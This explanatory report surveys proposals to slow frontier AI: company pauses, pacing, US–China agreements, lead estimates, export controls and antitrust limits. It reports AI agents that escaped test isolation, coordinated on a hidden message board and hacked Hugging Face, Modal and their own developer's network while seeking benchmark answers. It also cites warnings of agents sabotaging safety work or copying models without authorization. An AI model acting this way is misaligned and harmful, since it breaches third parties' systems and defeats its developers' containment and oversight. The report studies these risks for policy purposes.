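# Slowing Frontier AI Alone or Together: Unilateral Restraint, Agreements with China, and Verification

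## What does slowing frontier AI mean, and who could do it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, lead that work, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Slowing frontier AI means delaying stronger models. People could keep using existing models such as ChatGPT as they do today, even if companies stopped building more powerful ones tomorrow (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). Proposals differ over which part of the work to restrict and how many companies or countries would have to agree first.

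### How companies build a frontier model

A company starts by training a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, on a vast body of text, images and code. The network predicts a piece of the data, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and this repeats until the model has general abilities. Companies call this stage pre-training, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the longest and most expensive stage. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, and the procedure strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Running the finished model is called inference. Inference has become expensive too, because companies now sell agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. According to Westenberg's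 *Is Compute the New Oil?* (2026), one request to an agent can use more computing than hundreds of chatbot prompts did in 2023.

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, or the stock of chips that can do it. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 roughly 3,000 years. At that speed, 30,000 H100s would take about 39 days, but in practice they would need longer because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Developers therefore train frontier models in data centers that hold many thousands of linked chips.

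Those chips are scarce. According to Westenberg, Amazon raised its price for reserved H100s from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026, even though the chip dates from 2022 and older chips normally get cheaper. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centers, chips, power and cooling in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

### Why speed became the issue

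Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training and testing new AI systems. It could create a feedback loop in which a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code.

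Research requires deciding which experiments are worth running as well as writing code. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence on both and found that AI's ability to choose experiments is less clear but advancing quickly. In one trial on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar time budget managed 23 percent. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates in a simple forecast that AI will automate over 99 percent of AI research tasks in 2032.

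It is less certain that this has already sped up progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. IFP countered such claims with independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent speedup as of August. It added that full automation might only keep the existing trend going if data or some other input ran short. By November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was describing a new report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's work, along with similar though less alarming evidence from OpenAI. There is therefore a stronger case for preparing for a runaway than for believing that one has begun.

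Speed matters because making AI safe takes time, and the time needed does not shrink when research accelerates. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. IFP asks what defenders would do if jumps of that size came every week, or every day. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that once AI agents do the research, fewer humans see what happens inside it, and a faulty agent could sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorized copy of a model on the developer's own servers. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concluded that no lab had solved alignment (making a model's goals match its developers' intentions) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much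 longer.

### What a slowdown could restrict

The oldest proposal is to limit the size of training runs. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A limit on large runs still allows smaller experiments, which can offset part of the delay. UA.News reported that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research when it postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and that Amodei acknowledged this would make up some of the lost time.

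Post-training needs its own rule because a developer can make an existing model much more capable without pre-training a new one. After the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI delayed its reinforcement-learning runs on frontier models.

A rule could also restrict automated AI research directly. Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model to improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Amodei suggests that a future law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and exempt safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting the chips that research may use. Their illustrative company spends 64 percent of its compute on making models more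 capable and 19 percent on serving customers. Their scheme would cut the share for capabilities to 19 percent, raise the share for customers to 51 percent, and give more to safety. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year, which they think is most likely too short unless governments use the time to set up something more durable.

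Deployment is the easiest stage to see from outside, but delaying it may not slow AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer testing before release as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. If research continued at full speed during a release delay, the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones would widen. IFP lists that gap among the dangers of automated research.

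Limiting the growth in chips is the slowest of these methods to take effect. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop producing chips capable of training frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but cannot efficiently train new ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They envision a stop of perhaps ten years. Ending production would not by itself remove the training chips already in data centers.

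### Pausing and pacing

A pause stops capability development for a time, while pacing limits its speed. Suppose developers working at full speed would reach some level of capability in twelve months. A six-month pause would move that date to month eighteen, and so would a year at half speed followed by a return to full speed. But under pacing, developers would have a series of intermediate models to study along the way.

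Amodei's argument depends on having models that show the deception or cheating researchers need to understand. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show either, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Leicht (2026) objects to a pause in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, arguing that developers would later resume from a worse position.

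A complete stop, with the chips switched off, has the practical advantage of not needing audited reports of what each company uses its compute for. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every milder scheme needs them. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

People who favor pacing do not yet agree on what it is. Lifland uses it to mean intervening to delay when AI of a given capability appears. Under IFP's proposal, analysts would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and if a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. The industry might still advance much faster under this proposal than it does today. An executive who endorses pacing has therefore not said which limit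 the company would accept.

### Who could act

A single company can slow down soonest because it needs nobody else's consent. Anthropic delayed its own training run, and in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got past safeguards and onto the internet. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. Rodriguez writes that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and draw away customers, investors and researchers. Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off holding back, yet each gains by going ahead whatever the others do.

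A national government can bind every company in its territory at once, which removes the dilemma among them. A US law would cover most of the leading developers and a very large share of the hardware. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A US state might act first. According to Hashim and colleagues, a report commissioned by California's governor called in November for power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Neither a national nor a state law would cover developers abroad.

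A group of allies could use the chip supply to restrain some countries that had not agreed to any limits. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese firm manufactures them, and Dutch and Japanese firms supply essential machines to the factories. Their governments could together impose export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips or chipmaking tools abroad. Amodei's plan moves from a commitment by one company to coordination among democracies and then to global coordination, though he does not insist on following that order strictly.

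An agreement between the United States and China would cover the countries that are home to the main competitors. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the two would be enough to begin with and that others would follow. Each would need a way to check the other's compliance. So far they have only announced an incident hotline, around the time of their September 2026 summit, and promised more talks. An agreement among nearly all states would also prevent developers from avoiding the limits by moving to a third country. It would take the longest to negotiate, and each additional government would have to be persuaded and inspected.

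A smaller group can act sooner but controls less. Anthropic's chief executive can postpone a training run on his own, whereas governments could spend years negotiating a treaty, and the companies expect to automate their research by 2028. Because so much compute is in the United States, going from one American company to the American government adds far more control than going from two governments to twenty might.

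### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to May, when agents in training runs first left one another messages on a shared software server and then found a way onto the internet. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. One of its teams noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled a server failure in early July did not understand what the messages meant. The company rebuilt the server and resumed testing.

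The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to find and exploit flaws in software. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. From July 9, agents looked for answers on outside services. They entered an application on the cloud platform Modal, then dozens of Hugging Face servers, where they obtained limited private data, and finally OpenAI's own research network. None of this improved their scores. An alert on July 19 led investigators to the activity, and OpenAI disclosed its part two days later.

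Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, for an independent analysis of only the events of July 7 to 13. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the signals the company had missed. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities, so the episode is better evidence about how labs contain models during testing than about the products people use. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic harm within six to twelve months.

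One week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Gold, for CNN, wrote less precisely that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

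The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The list included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped with the wording. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on LinkedIn headcounts, the signatories made up about 10 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google.

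The statement gives competition as the reason for involving governments, since every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down by itself. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to experts, the labs want a neutral party to hold them all to the same rules at the same time and verify that they comply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) replied a week later in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States may do better to start with domestic rules and widen them afterwards. They argue that Chinese companies copy abilities cheaply by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so weaker American models would give those companies less to copy.

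## What happens if one side slows down alone?

The usual argument against slowing down alone is that if American developers held back, their rivals would carry on and eventually catch up, with systems no safer than the ones the Americans had declined to build. By then the United States would also have lost much of its influence over how the world uses AI, so it would have given up its lead for very little. The same argument applies to a single company, with other companies as the rivals. Some of these premises have much better support than others.

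### Would rivals carry on?

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported, but nobody paused in response. Google and Meta released new products the same week, and Anthropic itself released two new models on June 9, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). These launches are only weak evidence about how rivals would behave during a long American slowdown, because the work behind them began months earlier.

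Chinese developers have reasons to keep working that do not depend on the Americans. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services, rather than race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. He added that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building that too. Beijing would want these practical uses just as much if American labs slowed down. It is less certain that Chinese companies would push past the point the Americans had reached, because they would then have to do the exploratory research themselves.

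### How far behind are they?

A lead is the time a follower would need, at its present pace, to reach the leader's present capability. Nobody can observe that directly, so analysts instead estimate how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. The two figures match only if both sides are improving at about the same speed.

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, its analysts took the best Chinese score and counted back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months. It was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025.

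Epoch AI found that between January 1 and May 28, 2026, open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to download and run, lagged closed models by an average of four months. This gap is a reasonable stand-in for the one between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The four-month figure rests on a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of repeated re-estimates of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs do not always release their best models.

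The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared hacking ability alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The strongest open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind the frontier.

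AISI puts less weight on the network attacks because it has fewer of them than short tasks. When a model stalls partway through an attack, the results also do not show whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI does not predict that open models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The open models' lag may have stopped shrinking since. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor, six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability.

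The measured gap depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 75 percent on a public set of programming problems, against 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 42 percent against GPT-5.5's 78 percent. The gap may be wider on the private test partly because developers cannot tune a model to problems they have never seen, but the public test also leaves strong models less room to pull ahead.

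*How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people running them often rent the open model from a hosting company that may serve a degraded copy. CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) put the top models 2.7 percent apart, while The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cited Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing a fall from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. These percentages don't convert into months, because when every strong model scores above 90 on a test, the last few points can take a long time to gain.

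The evidence therefore seems to support a lead of four to seven months, and the private tests point to the upper end. A single American company has a much shorter lead. On Epoch's index, Google took the top score from OpenAI on February 19, 2026, and OpenAI regained it on March 5.

### How long would the lead last?

Suppose the leader and the follower are now progressing at the same pace, and call that pace 1. The leader slows to a fraction s of it. Some share of the follower's progress, σ (sigma), depends on the leader, for instance because the follower copies the leader's models. That share slows down as well, so the follower's new pace is (1 − σ) + σs. The follower gains on the leader at the difference between their paces, which simplifies to (1 − s)(1 − σ). A lead of g months then lasts

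g / ((1 − s)(1 − σ)) months.

If a leader with a seven-month lead drops to half speed, a fully independent follower (σ = 0) gains half a month every month and catches up after 14 months. If half the follower's progress depends on the leader (σ = 0.5), the follower slows to three-quarters of its old pace, gains a quarter of a month every month, and catches up after 28 months.

| Leader's pace | Months until a 7-month lead is gone, σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
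|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop (s = 0) | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Half speed (s = 0.5) | 14 | 19 | 28 |
| 90 percent of former speed (s = 0.9) | 70 | 93 | 140 |

With a four-month lead, every figure falls by a little over 40 percent.

The bottom row applies to milder measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If such rules slowed a developer by a tenth, a seven-month lead would last almost six years even against a fully independent follower. People who warn that America would lose the race by slowing down must be assuming much more drastic measures or a much shorter lead.

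Slowing more gently makes the lead last longer, which gives safety research more calendar time, but it does not increase the total delay. By the time the follower catches up, the slowdown has delayed the frontier by g / (1 − σ) months, whatever speed the leader chose. That is seven months if the follower is independent and 14 if σ is 0.5.

The formula leaves out several things. A follower that saw a chance to win might spend more and speed up, which would shorten all these times. The follower would probably also depend less on the leader as the gap closed, because it would have less left to copy. And if AI systems began to automate AI research, it would be a poor assumption that both sides move at the same pace, since a few months' lead could become a very large difference in capability.

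### How much do followers depend on the leader?

Nobody has measured σ, but the clearest evidence that it is above zero comes from distillation. According to Chan, Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented others, which used networks of accounts to hide where the requests came from. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's account, explains that having a strong model to imitate turns part of an expensive process of discovery into a cheaper learning problem. Each new Western frontier model therefore gives Chinese labs another model to learn from.

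The followers' progress with few chips is also indirect evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese company, MiniMax, combined. Yet Z.ai stayed within months of the frontier. Copying could explain that, but Chan also lists more efficient models, smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. The spending figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

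Chan does not think distillation fully explains China's progress, because it can improve a model only to a limited extent. He also points to original Chinese work that American researchers recognize. For example, DeepSeek developed a form of attention that needs less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Attention is the step in which a model computes which parts of a text are relevant to one another. Z.ai could have adopted DeepSeek's method regardless of what American labs were doing.

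Published methods and open weights probably add less to σ than distillation does. Methods spread in both directions, and the essay *America First* notes that American labs now rely on several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered. The best American models are closed, so a Chinese lab can query them but cannot download their weights.

The leader can also influence followers just by showing that something is possible. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese labs "scrambled to develop and release their own models" after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An American slowdown could not undo such demonstrations, but it could delay the next one, and with it a rival's decision that a new line of research was worth funding.

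*America First* bases its case for acting alone on this dependence. If Chinese labs mostly follow American models, then slowing those models would slow everyone without a treaty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when they recommended starting with domestic rules. *America First* calls its own version speculation without much empirical grounding, and proposes settling the question by measuring what proportion (σ) of each new foreign model comes from the public capabilities of American ones. At σ = 1, the follower could never overtake, and the United States could slow down for as long as it liked. At σ = 0, it would have only its seven months. The evidence rules out both extremes but does little to narrow the range between them, so the table's value of 0.5 is an illustration rather than an estimate.

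Two complications weaken the case for acting alone. First, distillation depends on models that the public can use, so American companies could slow a follower by holding back releases while continuing their research at full speed. That would protect their lead but would not slow the frontier. Second, American companies are working together to block distillation. If they succeed, Chinese labs will fall further behind at first, but their progress will then depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow China less.

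### Would the rivals' systems be less safe?

If safety means resistance to misuse, the leading Chinese open models do worse than the American ones. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, although it refused most openly malicious requests. The nonprofit SaferAI found no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In any case, users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and its developer cannot recall it.

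Safety can also mean that a system stays under its developer's control. None of these tests measured that, and the American record is not reassuring, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes Chinese AI regulation as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, and says that it has not dramatically slowed innovation. Carnegie adds that future advances in safety testing could just as well come from China. Rules for registering products do not prove that a regulator could contain a dangerous research model, but they are a reason not to assume that frontier development led by China would be more reckless.

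Even if Chinese companies' systems are less safe, an American slowdown would not make them arrive sooner unless those companies responded by speeding up. Otherwise, they would reach a given level of capability on the same date as before, or later if they depend on American progress. But as the American lead shrank, defenders would have less warning. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. A slowdown that exempted defensive work could preserve some of that time.

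### What would the slower side lose?

Influence depends partly on whose models people use, and people do not always choose the most capable one. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, although American models still perform better. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and inexpensive. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. American companies have so far earned much more than Chinese ones because they sell access to their models. That income is more exposed to a slowdown. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, can already do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's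 growth.

The companies' conduct shows how seriously they take this risk. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its development of stronger models to safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition greatly weakens the pledge for a company whose lead may last only a few weeks.

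In its June statement, Anthropic replaced the pledge with a conditional offer to pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. According to Fudan University, Anthropic reasoned that a lab pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims, and that a useful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. The Fudan analysts were skeptical, calling Anthropic's own willingness to take part vague and pointing out that it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days before the statement. The timing is a fair reason to question Anthropic's motive, but it doesn't affect whether the reasoning about a lone pause is correct.

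Within weeks, though, companies began to slow down on their own. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and had held back its largest planned frontier run until August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, on September 3. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning work for several weeks.

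OpenAI's September pause was broader and also restricted running its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume training only once it was confident in new safeguards.

A company can evidently stop some of its most important work without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI's pauses followed failures to contain its own agents, which gave it a reason to stop regardless of what its competitors did, and its summer pause ended within weeks. None of these episodes tested whether a company could hold back for a year while customers and researchers left for a competitor. They were also too short to show how much Chinese progress depends on American progress. Analysts can measure the gap between the two countries only to within a few months, so a few weeks' delay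 at one American company would be hard to detect.

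## Could democracies slow down while holding China back?

Some advocates of a slowdown want the United States and its allies to widen their lead over China and spend the extra months on safety. These countries would restrict China's supply of chips and chipmaking machines, protect their models against theft and distillation, and put common limits on their own companies. The best-known advocate of this approach is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

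In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, columnist Aditya Sinha objects that Amodei wants America to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. This is possible in principle if controls slow China more than limits at home slow America. Suppose both countries now make one month of progress per month. If the limits cut America's pace to 0.75 and the controls cut China's to 0.5, America's lead grows by a quarter of a month every month. If the controls cut China's pace only to 0.9, the lead shrinks by 0.15 months every month, and a seven-month lead runs out in just under four years.

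### The case for a wide lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens its export controls, pays for stronger enforcement and curbs distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match that year's big advances until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models stay a few months behind, and Chinese companies win customers around the world with cheap systems that are good enough.

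Anthropic mainly fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the strongest AI for surveillance, repression and military power. It also argues that a close race makes AI less safe, because companies feel pressure to release models with less testing and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic expects a long American lead to relieve that pressure and give Washington more influence over AI safety in China. But the paper's recommendations, which are to close the loopholes, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad, would not slow American companies down.

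In June, Amodei widened the plan to other countries. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, so that companies would face compatible standards across the coalition. He wants membership to be attractive enough that less like-minded countries would accept the coalition's standards to join.

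### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei still thought slowing down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he was proposing a slowdown. He attributed the change to the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI and to the Hugging Face break-in.

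In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this by itself. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei divides that last step into four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China.

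In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for an American law. The first three would let regulators see inside the companies. A company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test models for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of control, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

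The fourth principle is to limit the speed of AI self-improvement. Amodei accepts that developers use AI to help with their research, but he wants to prevent a model from building its successor with no human involvement. He would do this through the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

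Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's own 14-day trial hopelessly short. He supposes that a runaway would take six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then delay it by 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months if each wait lasted 60 to 90 days. These figures are upper limits because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

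Under the last principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures a company must have in place before crossing them. It could block training or deployment until the company complied. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but according to Diario TI he proposes no specific thresholds. How much the law would slow anyone therefore depends almost entirely on thresholds that nobody has set yet.

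He adds that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. He also wants chip controls and limits on China's remote use of data centers alongside the domestic rules.

### Why he rejects a pause

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

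In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the argument about authoritarian states seems to apply only to a pause without China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome a pause that included everyone who mattered. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or would realize in time if it could not. This criticism seems fair, since the other two reasons matter little if the systems turn out to be unsafe.

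A temporary pause inside the United States might be easier to enforce than Amodei's plan, although he calls a pause infeasible. Lifland and colleagues list such a pause as the first and simplest of their four options. For example, the government could require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

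### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

The Sherman Act of 1890, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually find a plain agreement among competitors to limit output illegal without considering its benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court could conclude that they had conspired to withhold a better product. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

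A safety motive might not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. A society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense and said such arguments belonged before Congress. European law has a similar ban on restrictive agreements, so allied companies could still be liable there even if Washington granted an exemption.

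Each company may still slow down on its own, and rivals may jointly ask a legislature for rules. Courts also tend to be more lenient about shared technical standards than about limits on output. A common limit on speed is the most useful kind of coordination for pacing, but also the riskiest legally. Amodei acknowledges that some of what he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support. In September he asked for an antitrust waiver. His November plan largely avoids the problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made a deal with one another.

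Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the related objection that established companies can afford to comply with heavy regulation but newcomers cannot. Amodei replies that he intends the law to apply only to frontier companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces a complaint that Anthropic's sample bill covers any model trained with 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. If that is accurate, the bill would reach well beyond the leading companies.

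The suspicion has already had political effects. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump in August and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs.

### How well do the controls work?

Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Export controls have limited that access considerably. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, which would give the Chinese labs about 6 percent of the combined total. Parrack's lower estimate of nine to one compares the two countries rather than their labs, and would give China 10 percent.

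China's own factories are not close to filling the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These are forecasts based on published plans, and Huawei could do better or worse. The comparison also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the American advantage is larger than these figures show. Chinese factories lack extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. They can still get some older machines, and servicing for them, through gaps in the export rules.

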